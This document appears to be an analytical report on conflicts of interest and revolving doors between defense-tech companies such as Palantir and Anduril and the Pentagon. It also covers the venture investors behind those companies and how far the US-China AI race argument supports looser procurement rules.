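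The Army gave its fullest account a year later, in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). A spokesman said that the officers had to file financial disclosures, recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, and take no part in choosing suppliers, and that lawyers reviewed each task they took on. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 report, since Sankar could stay out of Palantir's affairs while in uniform and still sell to the Army during his working week. But the disclosures are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well the system works.

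On July 1, 2025, the watchdog group Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The group argued that the four could use their positions or inside information to help their employers, MeriTalk reported. The inspector general does not appear to have published any findings.

The Army has described the officers' work only briefly and hasn't published who did what. *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (U.S. Army, 2026) credits them with influencing the service's analysis of munitions supply chains, investments in its own factories, and early strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Several of these areas are close to what the officers' companies sell. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not work on AI programs as a reservist and had helped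 with managing talent. If so, one of the others may have done the munitions work.

It is also hard to tell whether the officers changed anyone's mind, because the Army's leaders already wanted to buy more from startups. In May 2025, a month before the ceremony, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said on a podcast that he would consider it a success if one of the primes went out of business within two years and the rest got stronger. In August, Harper (2026) reported Driscoll's resignation in *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll submits resignation*.

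### Business Operators for National Defense

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a program that places people with corporate experience in Pentagon offices to find out what is slowing the production and delivery of weapons. The program had already engaged more than 70 former corporate officers and wanted about 250, according to the law firm Baker Botts' note to clients, *Pentagon Recruits Business Operators for National Defense*. The firm told companies that BOND offered industry a direct channel to shape policy, and advised them to look into possible conflicts of interest before taking part.

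How the rules apply is unclear. Section 208 would cover participants whom the Pentagon hires as employees, even temporarily, but not executives whose companies lend them to the department as contractors. According to an analyst whom Senator Warren cited in July, the Pentagon's announcement did not specify which ethics screening, financial disclosure or recusal rules participants had to follow.

Warren sent her letter to Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg and the head of the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon office that lends to and invests in companies. She wrote that there seemed to be no way to learn who was taking part in BOND and nothing to stop them from acting in their own financial interest. She also objected to the Pentagon's request for $88 million for the program in fiscal 2027. Her press release, *Warren Slams Department of Defense for Turning Over Contracting Office*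 (2026), conflates BOND recruits with investment staff at the Office of Strategic Capital. The salaries of up to $438,000 and a headhunter's promise of "unmatched access" to officials relate to the investment staff, not to BOND.

Congress has begun to respond. In August Senator Elizabeth Warren's office asked the inspector general to assess several proposals for the next defense authorization act (*Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process*, 2026). One, an amendment, would require a code of conduct for staff of the Office of Strategic Capital and the Pentagon's other investment arms. The code might not cover BOND, since its participants work on production and purchasing.

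### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On August 4, 2026, Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", which DefenseScoop describes in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. The memo is the clearest public link so far between BOND and money for a particular company.

Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and the prime contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions and the vehicles that deliver them, and that this had already led to improvements. He told the Pentagon's purchasing chief and its comptroller, who manages the budget, to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services through March 31, 2027". He also told them to work with the military services on ways to pay for further work through the end of 2028, if necessary. He did not name the products or say which budgets the money should come from.

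The sum is a spending ceiling for a period of just under eight months, and it equals about 27 percent of Palantir's defense revenue for all of fiscal 2025. The memo isn't a contract, so officials would still need a legal way to buy the services, perhaps through one of the large agreements Palantir already has.

Two unnamed sources told DefenseScoop that BOND had influenced the memo, and that the memo illustrated the government's plans to speed up its adoption of Palantir's products. An unnamed Pentagon official called the memo "standard practice" and said the department routinely issued similar ones for many suppliers. But the official also said the memo reflected work with industry under BOND, which supports the sources' claim that BOND had influenced it. The official declined to give examples of memos that BOND had influenced for other companies, which would have helped show that Palantir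 had received no special treatment.

The episode does not show that Palantir caused the decision. DefenseScoop did not report that anyone from Palantir worked in BOND, or that the company had asked for the money. Executives from other companies may have seen the software in use and recommended it because it worked. Stronger evidence would be a request from Palantir that predates the memo, or a BOND participant with a stake in the company. BOND's participants are not publicly known, so outsiders can't check whether any of them had such a stake.

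The memo also shows why the Army's silence about Detachment 201 matters. The Army credits the four officers with influencing its analysis of munitions supply chains, and Palantir was soon to receive more money for helping the Pentagon with munitions production. The two may be unconnected, but the public can only guess because the Army has not published the officers' assignments.

### Full-time officials

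Full-time officials have the most power and face the strictest rules. One example is Obadal, who served in the Army for nearly three decades before joining the startup Anduril. The company paid him $631,000 in salary and bonuses over the period covered by his disclosure form, according to ProPublica's *Michael Obadal*. As under secretary, he would help oversee the Army's budget and weapons decisions. He planned to keep Anduril stock worth between $250,000 and $500,000 and recuse himself from matters affecting the company. Anduril was privately held, so he could not sell the shares on an exchange.

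Several senators objected at the nominee's May 2025 hearing, according to Breaking Defense's *Army undersecretary nominee faces questions about financial ties to Anduril* (2025). Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said she had no inherent problem with the Army's modernization plan, but objected that much of it involved drones and other things Anduril makes, and that soldiers would see a leader doing what they could not. Warren pointed out that recusal would not cover Army decisions too broad to count as particular matters. She also noted that earlier Pentagon officials, including Lloyd Austin and Frank Kendall, had agreed to recuse themselves for four years from contracts and similar matters involving their former employers.

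Obadal relented in August and asked to revise his ethics agreement so that he would hold no Anduril equity, according to *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks* (Minadeo, 2025). The Senate confirmed him in September, 51 to 47.

Giving up the shares removed both his financial motive and the legal basis for his broadest recusal. While he owned stock, section 208 kept him out of any particular matter that would predictably affect Anduril, including a rule for all drone makers. Without the stock, the main restriction left from his original agreement is a two-year ban, under a 2021 law, on matters in which Anduril is a party, such as a contract. The Army's TITAN order from Anduril in September 2026 fell within the two years, so he had to stay out of it unless ethics officials authorized him to take part. *‘Noticeable shift in warfare’* (Simkins, October 2026) placed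 him at the center of the Army's efforts to change how it buys weapons. The two-year ban does not cover general policy of that kind.

The exemption for small holdings has also come up in Obadal's case. He bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day the company went public in June 2026. SpaceX does billions of dollars of business with the Pentagon but has no contracts with the Army. An Army spokesman said the purchase was well below the legal threshold, according to NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor*. A purchase of that size is unlikely to sway anyone's decisions about missiles. The Project On Government Oversight would still prefer a ban on such holdings, which would be easier to enforce.

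A stricter rule covers some investments but was not designed with startups in mind. Pentagon standards bar Hegseth from owning stock in ten major companies, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, Good Morning America reported. The Pentagon ranks contractors by their awards over five years, so the list will include the large prime contractors long before it includes a young company whose value could double with one large contract.

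Feinberg comes from private equity rather than a startup, having co-founded the investment firm Cerberus in 1992. He reported assets of at least $2 billion when Trump nominated him. He agreed to divest his stake in the firm, possibly by giving assets to trusts for his adult children, whose interests section 208 does not cover. ProPublica found that he was also allowed to keep paying Cerberus for tax, accounting and health care services, initially until April 2026 and later with no end date. A Cerberus spokesperson said that Feinberg had divested and took no part in the firm's operations, and that ethics officials had approved the services in advance.

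ProPublica also found that at least four companies owned by Cerberus had won contracts for Golden Dome, the missile defense project whose director reports to Feinberg. More than 2,000 companies had won such awards, which makes the finding less damning. The Pentagon said Feinberg had no direct responsibility for the project's purchases. ProPublica did not report any stake in Palantir, so his finances don't explain the August memo. A month later, Stone, Banco and Jeans (2026) reported in *White House reviews candidates to replace Hegseth deputy, sources say* that the White House had looked at possible replacements for Feinberg but had not decided to remove him.

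Two White House appointments show how little section 208 restricts people who work on strategy. A national strategy affects so many companies that advising on it will seldom count as a particular matter. Michael Kratsios worked for Thiel's investment firm, became the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, and joined Scale AI in 2021. He returned in 2025 to run the White House science office, which helps write national AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a part-time post that let him keep his job at his firm. The White House gave him waivers in 2025 to work on both subjects despite the investments he still held.

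Trump has removed many of the people who enforce these rules. In early 2025 he fired 17 inspectors general and the head of the Office of Government Ethics. He also canceled an order by President Biden that had required appointees to stay away from their former lobbying clients and issues for two years. The Pentagon calls its ethics system "rigorous".

### Between Palantir and the Pentagon's AI office

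Less prominent staff also move between the companies and the Pentagon. The Tech Transparency Project identified six people who had worked both at Palantir and in or close to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Three went from the government to Palantir, including Greg Little, one of the office's first leaders, and David Spirk, the Pentagon's former chief data officer. The other three had worked for Palantir first, although one, Will Thibeau, said he had been a contractor at the office, not an employee.

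Joseph Larson moved between the Pentagon and defense technology companies most often. He worked on AI policy at Palantir for four years before joining the Pentagon in 2016, where he became deputy chief of Project Maven. While he was there, Anduril reportedly won a contract to work on the project. Two months after he left in 2019, news reports revealed that Palantir also had a Maven contract. He later worked at Anduril, returned to the Pentagon to lead Maven, became a deputy chief of its AI office, and rejoined Anduril as a senior vice president in March 2024.

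The Tech Transparency Project does not show that Larson had any part in awarding either contract, though the timing looks suspicious. Google's departure had left the Pentagon short of companies willing to do the work, and Palantir and Anduril were two obvious candidates. Six people is also a small number, and nobody has counted how many moved between the office and other suppliers. Palantir hires from both parties and from many agencies. Wendy Anderson, a senior executive there, was deputy chief of staff to one of President Obama's defense secretaries. In the other direction, Trump made Gregory Barbaccia, a former head of intelligence at Palantir, the federal chief information officer, and nominated Jacob Helberg, an adviser to its chief executive, to a senior State Department post.

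US law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific contract they worked on. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old department. Both rules cover contact with officials, so a former official can generally still tell colleagues at the company whom to call and what to offer. Section 208 applies once an official starts negotiating for a job, so it can't prevent an official from favoring a company that might make an offer in a few years.

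### The case for hiring from industry

The Pentagon needs people who know how to build modern software, and most of them work for companies. Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, analysts and congressional aides about Detachment 201 and found strong support for bringing senior technical people into uniform. The Army's spokesman argued that the country had often done this in wartime and was now doing it early enough to prepare. Miller said the first four officers had helped the Army place software developers in combat units and adapt methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. He also said that units respond differently to an adviser who wears the uniform and can deploy with them.

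Nearly all of the people Military.com interviewed also had concerns, mostly about how the Army had gone about it. Several officials warned that future contracts with the executives' companies would look like favoritism and could damage relations with competitors. Someone who has spent years building AI products for the military may also sincerely believe that the military needs more of them, which disclosure forms can't capture and recusal doesn't address. A board or unit with many such people will probably give expert advice on how to adopt AI and less useful advice on when not to.

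The shortage of expertise is a good reason to hire from industry, but a weaker reason to let people keep a stake in a supplier. Obadal gave up his Anduril stock and still took the job. When the Army expanded Detachment 201 in June 2026, it chose three new reserve officers without close ties to the weapons business. One is chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, one works for a venture firm, and the third co-founded Facebook's AI research group. A strict rule against keeping such stakes would still turn some people away, especially founders, whose shares in a private company may be most of their wealth and impossible to sell quickly.

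## The investors behind the companies

Venture capital firms own large stakes in the defense startups. Like the founders, they hold private shares that they can't easily sell. They also have a deadline, because a venture fund has to pay back its own investors, and Pentagon budgets and purchasing rules affect whether it can.

### How a venture fund makes money

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys minority stakes in young companies. It typically has ten years to return the money with a large profit. The profit comes when a company lists its shares on an exchange or is bought by a larger one, as Mela Louise Norman, a partner at the venture firm New Vista Capital, explains in *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

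Most startups disappoint, so a few have to do extremely well. MacGregor and Halcrow (2024), in *VCs as Transition Partners*, give the returns investors expect at each stage: 100 times their money when a company is still building a prototype, 10 to 15 times in the next round, and 3 to 5 times in the latest rounds. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups. If ten fail and nine return only what the fund paid, the fund gets back $45 million. For the fund to triple its $100 million, the last company has to return $255 million, or 51 times what the fund invested in it.

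A startup that can support itself on small research contracts is therefore of little use to its investors. *DoW Contracting for Startups 101* (McEntush, Hay and Oliver, 2026), a guide from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, tells founders that they need a funded program in the Pentagon's budget to reach real scale.

Congress makes this harder by passing budgets late. Until a budget passes, a continuing resolution holds spending at the previous year's level and mostly prevents new programs from starting. According to McEntush and colleagues, the government has operated under one in each of the last five budget cycles, usually for two or three months. MacGregor and Halcrow write that a startup's venture money may last only one or two years, and Norman calls a continuing resolution potentially "lethal" for such a company. Any delay, including time spent on testing, also uses up part of the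 fund's ten-year life.

### Why a fund may lobby for general rules

A fund with stakes in many defense startups can profit from lobbying for a rule change even when no single startup would. Suppose a campaign to loosen a purchasing rule would cost $1 million and add $500,000 to the value of every defense startup. A startup that paid for the campaign alone would lose money. A fund that owned 20 percent of each of 15 startups would gain $1.5 million, which is $500,000 more than the cost of the whole campaign.

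Norman's recommendations fit this pattern. She asks Congress to pass defense budgets on time, let the Pentagon buy more kinds of weapons under multiyear contracts, and fund more lending by the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. She names no company in these requests, but each would help many of them. She openly connects the requests to investors' interests, writing that defense can last as a venture investment only if government demand continues through elections and budget cycles.

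The argument has limits, because startups can share lobbying costs through an association, and a company as large as Anduril may gain enough from a new rule to lobby for it alone. A fund's holdings are also rarely equal in value. If one company accounts for most of a fund's profit, the fund's interests are close to that company's, and the fund might prefer rules that favor established suppliers over newcomers.

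### What Anduril's price assumes

Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026, about 66 times the $912 million in defense revenue that Toh and Ayoub count for fiscal 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the company had raised $5 billion in May, but gave an older valuation of $30.5 billion from Crunchbase, a company database, which is still 33 times that revenue.

Investors usually value large listed contractors at a low single-digit multiple of their yearly sales. At three times sales, Anduril would need revenue of $20 billion a year to be worth $60 billion. The Washington Times reports that Anduril has a ten-year military contract worth more than $20 billion. If the military spent all of it, Anduril would receive an average of about $2 billion a year, so the valuation depends on much larger orders that the company has not yet received.

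The ratio of 66 makes the price look more extreme than it is. It leaves out Anduril's other customers, such as border agencies and foreign governments, as well as classified work and orders the company hasn't yet been paid for. It also compares a 2026 price with 2025 revenue, and Anduril is growing fast. If its defense revenue kept rising at its past rate of 143 percent a year, it would pass $20 billion in under four years. Few companies grow that fast for so long, and the Pentagon would have to find the money. According to a May essay from CNAS (2026), the Pentagon would have to shrink older programs. A larger defense budget would be easier politically, since the members of Congress who protect those programs wouldn't have to give anything up.

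### Investment compared with government orders

Estimates of 2025 investment in defense startups differ by a factor of five. PitchBook, a financial data company, puts the total at $49 billion, up from about $27 billion in 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Crunchbase's total is $9.6 billion.

Most of the gap probably comes from which companies Crunchbase and PitchBook count. Crunchbase's total covers companies with products in its military, national security and law enforcement categories. PitchBook almost certainly includes many more dual-use companies, which sell to both civilian and military customers. Norman's estimate, which explicitly includes dual-use companies, is roughly $40 billion. A satellite company with a few military customers could add its whole funding round to a broad total and nothing to a narrow one.

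Earlier estimates of investment in defense companies also varied widely. In a 2024 Quincy Institute brief, *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, Michael Brenes and William Hartung found newspaper estimates that ranged from about $6 billion a year to $33 billion for 2022 alone. They blame a lack of transparency. Private companies do disclose little, but better disclosure wouldn't settle which companies count as defense companies.

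The government spent much less than investors did. According to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026), federal agencies obligated $4.3 billion to investor-backed national security companies in fiscal 2025, 22 percent more than the year before. That equals 45 percent of Crunchbase's investment total and 9 percent of PitchBook's. The comparison is rough because the $4.3 billion comes from a ranking of 100 companies and probably leaves out the rest of the sector, and because an investment made in one year may pay for several years of work.

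The startups' share of Pentagon contract money also depends on the count:

- The 100 ranked companies received 0.5 percent of it, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026).
- CNAS puts the share of defense startups in 2025 at 1.3 percent, up from 0.6 percent a year earlier.
- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that companies outside the traditional defense industry received more than $120 billion in fiscal 2025. This much wider category can include large commercial firms that no venture fund owns.

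After a decade of growing investment and lobbying, the companies still receive around one percent of the Pentagon's contract money, which is evidence against strong claims about the investors' power. But investors who have paid for growth that hasn't happened have a strong reason to press the government for more orders.

Funding is concentrated in a few companies. Anduril, Shield AI and Saronic raised $8.75 billion, or 60 percent, of the $14.6 billion that Crunchbase counted for 2026 by mid-June.

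### Who owns what

Many of the funds own stakes in the same companies. The table lists some of their holdings and the people who have another role in the industry or close ties to the government.

| Investor | Some of its companies | People with other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX | Peter Thiel, Palantir cofounder; Trae Stephens, Anduril cofounder |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Anduril, Shield AI, Saronic | Marc Andreessen, Defense Policy Board member |
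| 8VC | Anduril | Joe Lonsdale, Palantir cofounder |
| Lux Capital | Anduril | – |
| General Catalyst | Anduril | – |
| In-Q-Tel | Palantir, Anduril | funded by the intelligence agencies |
| 1789 Capital | Reflection AI | Donald Trump Jr., the president's son |

In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA, invested about $2 million in Palantir early on, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It later backed Anduril, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). So the government was an investor in both companies as well as a customer.

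In-Q-Tel also owns stakes in 33 of the 100 companies in the 2026 ranking, Axios reports. Alumni Ventures has 25, Washington Harbour Partners 16, Andreessen Horowitz 15, Lockheed Martin's venture arm 14 and the asset manager BlackRock 11. The six hold 114 stakes among the 100 companies, so some companies must have more than one of them as an investor.

Startups and primes aren't always on opposite sides, since Lockheed Martin profits if the startups it backs win contracts. But MacGregor and Halcrow put its venture arm's investments in 2024 at $200 million, less than 0.3 percent of Lockheed's yearly defense revenue. The company has far more to lose from changes that take money from its own aircraft and missiles.

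Some investors also started the companies they fund. Stephens is a partner at Founders Fund and a cofounder of Anduril, which the fund backed early. He stands to gain in both roles when he argues that investment in defense technology is critical to deterring unnecessary wars. He may still be sincere, and may have helped start Anduril because he believed this. But the founder and the fund are not independent voices for the same policy.

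1789 Capital has the closest family tie to the administration. Trump Jr. is a partner there and led its investment in Reflection AI, a startup that signed an agreement with the Pentagon in spring 2026 to provide AI on classified networks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats this as a warning sign of self-dealing but does not report that he influenced the agreement. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed similar agreements.

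### How investors speak on policy

The Silicon Valley Defense Group publishes the ranking of 100 companies, called the NatSec100. James Cross, an investment executive, helped found the group in 2015 to connect Silicon Valley with Washington. The bank JPMorgan sponsors the ranking. The *2025 NatSec100* asks the Pentagon to "pick winners" by awarding larger fixed-price contracts and creating more programs of record for companies outside the traditional industry. It also asks officials and lawmakers to make other transaction agreements a permanent, larger part of purchasing. The report came out in July 2025 and notes that executive orders and bills to change purchasing were already under way.

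To support its case, the group notes that the 2025 companies had raised $70.1 billion in private capital but received only $28.6 billion in federal awards, a gap it says the government must narrow. However, its formula ranks companies partly by how much private capital they have raised, so a large total is to be expected. Several of the companies also have big civilian businesses, so there is no obvious reason why their federal awards should match their private capital. Two newcomers to the top ten, Dataminr and X-energy, had large commercial operations before they set up units to sell to the government.

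Another association, the Software in Defense Coalition, wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2023 that the Pentagon had failed to use other transaction agreements "to their fullest extent". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Andreessen Horowitz promoted the same agreements in a 2025 blog post.

The Hill and Valley Forum brings investors, technology executives and members of Congress together in Washington every year. Its founders include Jacob Helberg, a former Palantir adviser, and Delian Asparouhov, a Founders Fund partner who also cofounded a space company. Helberg campaigned for the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, a cause that had more to do with China than with Pentagon purchasing. The New American Industrial Alliance has an even broader program. In 2025 its foundation and three think tanks published proposals to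 rebuild American manufacturing.

Venture firms also teach their companies to do their own political work. In a guide for startups, McEntush and colleagues advise them to work with Pentagon sponsors to "influence budget requests" and get to know the congressional staff who decide which programs receive money. A firm can then argue for general rules while each company asks for its own line in the budget. McEntush and colleagues also say the basics of selling to the Pentagon remain the same despite the reforms of late 2025, so one of the firms that wanted those reforms doesn't yet think they have transformed the market.

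The investors also gain influence through former officials. Norman was deputy chief of staff to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin before she joined New Vista. Brenes and Hartung write that retired officers who join venture firms don't count as lobbyists, which exempts them from the restrictions on lobbying their former offices. Lobbying disclosures will therefore omit some of the investors' influence, as well as the fund partners' campaign donations, which are reported elsewhere.

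It is harder to tell whether the investors persuaded the Pentagon or the reverse. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's official for industrial policy, said at a CNAS event in 2026 that the department had once asked venture and private equity firms to invest in defense and that almost all had refused. His account doesn't rule out that the firms influenced the government later, once they had billions of dollars at stake.

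### Who carries the risk

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, argues that this money is changing what the military buys and from whom. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, his 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, describes an arms industry spreading from Washington's suburbs to Silicon Valley. In 2026 he compared the investment boom to the California Gold Rush, except that the wealth at stake is taxpayers' money. He expects many startups to fail while defense budgets keep growing.

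Brenes and Hartung, whose institute favors military restraint, worry that investors seeking quick profits will push weapons into use before anyone understands their risks. They cite Wall Street Journal reporting that most small drones from American startups performed badly in Ukraine, where troops found them expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. They want Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, the nonpartisan expert body it closed in 1995. They also want Congress to make startups disclose their investors, partly because some of the money may come from foreign governments.

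Investors reply that they now take risks that taxpayers used to take. Former military officer Even Rogers, who founded the space company True Anomaly, said that venture capital would pay for "the hard stuff, building prototypes and testing". Two Andreessen Horowitz partners, Katherine Boyle and David Ulevitch, went further in 2023 and called many government programs for startups unnecessary because, they argued, venture investors are better judges of talent and risk.

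The collapse of Rebellion Defense supports the investors' case. The company raised $150 million from backers including Eric Schmidt and reached a valuation of $1 billion within two years. It bet its future on an AI tool for spotting battlefield threats, failed to win Pentagon money for it in 2023, and lost its chief executive. Brenes and Hartung concede that the losses were entirely private, whereas taxpayers often cover the cost when a large contractor's weapon runs late. They still call the collapse a warning, because the government might rescue a startup that held major contracts. Rebellion is poor evidence for that, since nobody rescued it, but the military had never depended on its software as it now depends on Palantir's.

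Contract terms also support the investors' case. According to the Silicon Valley Defense Group, 92 percent of the contracts its 2025 companies received were fixed-price, so the company normally bears the loss if the work costs more than planned.

The argument is weaker once a company moves from prototypes to mass production. Norman herself writes that the "early stage problem is largely solved" and that the challenge now is scale. To meet it, she wants government loans, loan guarantees and multiyear purchase commitments. Purchase commitments can lower the price of each weapon, and investors may not pay for a factory without them. Such support also returns some of the risk to taxpayers, who may have to repay a lender if a startup fails or keep buying a weapon the military no longer wants.

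## The argument that the United States is in an AI race with China

Defense startups and their investors want larger orders and looser rules, and the reason they give most often is China. They present AI policy as a contest with China in which delay is the main danger, an approach that critics call race framing. The argument has four steps:

1. China is close to the United States in AI, or already ahead.
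2. Military advantage goes to whichever country adopts AI first.
3. Rules slow adoption.
4. So the rules should give way.

The first three steps are factual claims, but the fourth is a recommendation that doesn't follow from them alone. It also depends on what a rule prevents and how much time the country would gain by dropping it. "AI" can mean anything from chatbots to armed drones, and "rules" anything from budget procedures to weapons tests, so people often use evidence about one kind of AI or rule to support a conclusion about another.

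### An idea older than the startups

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for what the Pentagon called a third offset strategy. The United States had offset larger Soviet armies with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with stealth and precision weapons from the 1970s on. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too. Robert Work argued for military AI as part of this search, three years before Anduril was founded.

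China's government then gave American officials another reason to believe the two countries were in an AI race. In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go, which Chinese commentators describe as a "Sputnik moment". Two months later, China's cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes both events in a chapter of its annual report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). By 2019, when Anduril was still a small company, the National Security Commission on AI was making the case to Congress for competing with China.

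### What the companies wrote

A few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Trae Stephens of Anduril and Founders Fund published *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022), one of the first manifestos from a startup. He wrote that China wins the Pentagon's simulations of a war with the United States, and that a Tesla contained more AI than any US military vehicle. He cited a Pentagon official's 2018 estimate that the United States took 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, while China took under seven. A passage from the longer version, reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), blames budgeting rules that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in the early 1960s.

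The 16-year average is weak evidence about AI because it covers military capabilities in general. A wargame's outcome also depends heavily on its assumptions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran an unclassified game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and reported in January 2023 that the invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on both sides. The American side ran out of long-range antiship missiles within about a week. This shortage supports the startups' complaints about production more than their claims about AI.

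Production is also the main theme of *The Defense Reformation*, which Shyam Sankar of Palantir published on October 31, 2024. Sankar (2025) gave the full text to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Statement by Shyam Sankar*. He calls China a "peer adversary", rejecting the usual term "near-peer" as a euphemism, and says the United States is in "an undeclared state of emergency". He writes that China is now the best at mass production, as America was in the Second World War.

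AI hardly appears in the essay. Sankar cites China as the reason for urgency, but the problems he describes have domestic causes. He blames the Pentagon's position as the only buyer, its practice of planning years ahead, and contracts that reimburse a company's costs whatever it delivers. Much of his evidence would be just as strong if China were no threat, such as his claim that SpaceX developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. He doesn't call for less testing of weapons or looser rules on autonomy in any of his 18 theses. He even praises Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program for over thirty years and was famous for strictly enforcing its safety standards, many of which he wrote. Rickover is therefore a poor example for anyone who thinks speed requires weak rules.

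*Mobilize*, the 2026 book Sankar wrote with his colleague Madeline Hart, goes further, warning of "a humiliating and bloody defeat" in a war with China, according to the review quoted in Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2026). The publisher, Post Hill Press, promotes it as a guide to winning a "defense technology race". The book's remedy is still mostly industrial, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Wake-Up Call for a Sleeping Giant* summarizes it as rebuilding the country's industrial base and making manufacturing a priority again. But when the book came out, Sankar told reporters that it was in the national interest for AI companies to work with the Pentagon, as reported in Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026).

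In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on advertising and consumer apps and has a duty to help defend the country that made it rich. They expect AI weapons to replace nuclear arms as the basis of deterrence, and they write that America's adversaries won't stop to debate whether to build them. They call for a new Manhattan Project to keep the best battlefield AI under the control of the United States and its allies. Their prediction about adversaries may well be right, and it is a reason to build AI weapons, but it doesn't determine how carefully to test them.

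On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" and pointed readers to a five-point plan, according to *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025).

Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder, set out the plan in a letter the company published. He wrote that leading technology companies put about 30 percent of their AI investment into data, while the government spent about 90 percent of its own on algorithms and neglected data and computing. He wanted the government to invest more like the companies and to make its own data ready for AI by 2027. Scale stood to gain because it sells data labeling. Wang also used the race with China to ask for more testing of the most advanced models, a service Scale sells too, and he wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology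 to write standards for the tests. Three months later he told Congress that staying ahead required a "national AI data reserve" and no patchwork of state rules, according to The Japan Times.

### How close China is

In 2024 the USCC judged that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. In March 2026, Luong (2026), an analyst at the commission, found in *Two Loops* that the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed dramatically in 2025, although the top American models remained a step ahead. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index at about a quarter of the price.

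The United States had a much larger lead in computing. By Luong's figures, the American model trained with the most computing power in 2025, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital that year, and China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. (Another estimate for China is $98 billion, which would still be less than a third of the American total.)

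So Wang was right that Chinese models were no longer more than a year behind. It is fair to call them "close" but not "ahead", at least for the most advanced models. Wang also claimed in his letter, without giving a source, that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. Even if that is correct, the figure leaves out private companies, which account for most American spending.

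All of this evidence concerns commercial models. There is little public evidence on which country has better targeting software or more soldiers who know how to use it. Stephens's comparison with a Tesla is certainly out of date, now that the Maven Smart System is in wide use. China's lead is clearer in manufacturing. The USCC found that China had a sizable advantage at every stage of the battery supply chain, which matters a great deal for small drones. This finding is closer to Sankar's argument than to Wang's.

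### Whether the first to adopt wins

In *Statement by Shyam Sankar*, Sankar (2024) told the House Armed Services Committee that "we are long past debating" whether AI is essential to deterrence. Most military planners would agree that AI is useful, but it is a much stronger claim that the first country to adopt it gains a lasting advantage.

Jacob Helberg, who advised Karp while serving on the USCC, went further at a hearing in February 2024. He argued that because China has four times as many people as the United States, matching American productivity per person could make its economy four times as large, and perhaps its military too. "So parity means the West is losing," he said, according to the hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The arithmetic is correct, but an economy catches up over decades through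 education, capital and institutions, and an early lead in AI would be only one influence on that.

History offers mixed support for the claim. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, the usual example of a decisive first move, lasted four years. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries became leading powers by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, more than by inventing them first. Luong describes a similar strategy in China, which releases cheap, open models and uses them in factories and logistics, where they generate data that improves the next models.

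Adopting AI may give a country a longer-lasting lead than inventing it, because a rival can copy a published model quickly but not an army's years of experience using it. This supports the startups' case for buying AI soon. Adoption also depends on soldiers trusting the systems enough to use them, and a few bad failures could delay it more than a slow contract would.

### Which rules should give way

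There is good evidence that some rules slow adoption. Late budgets can stop new programs for months. Sankar complains that the Pentagon takes two years to move money between projects, and that Palantir has waited twenty years for permission to connect its offices to the top-secret network. These rules concern money and security clearances, so evidence that they cause delays does not show that weapons testing takes too long, let alone that state laws on AI companies hold back the military.

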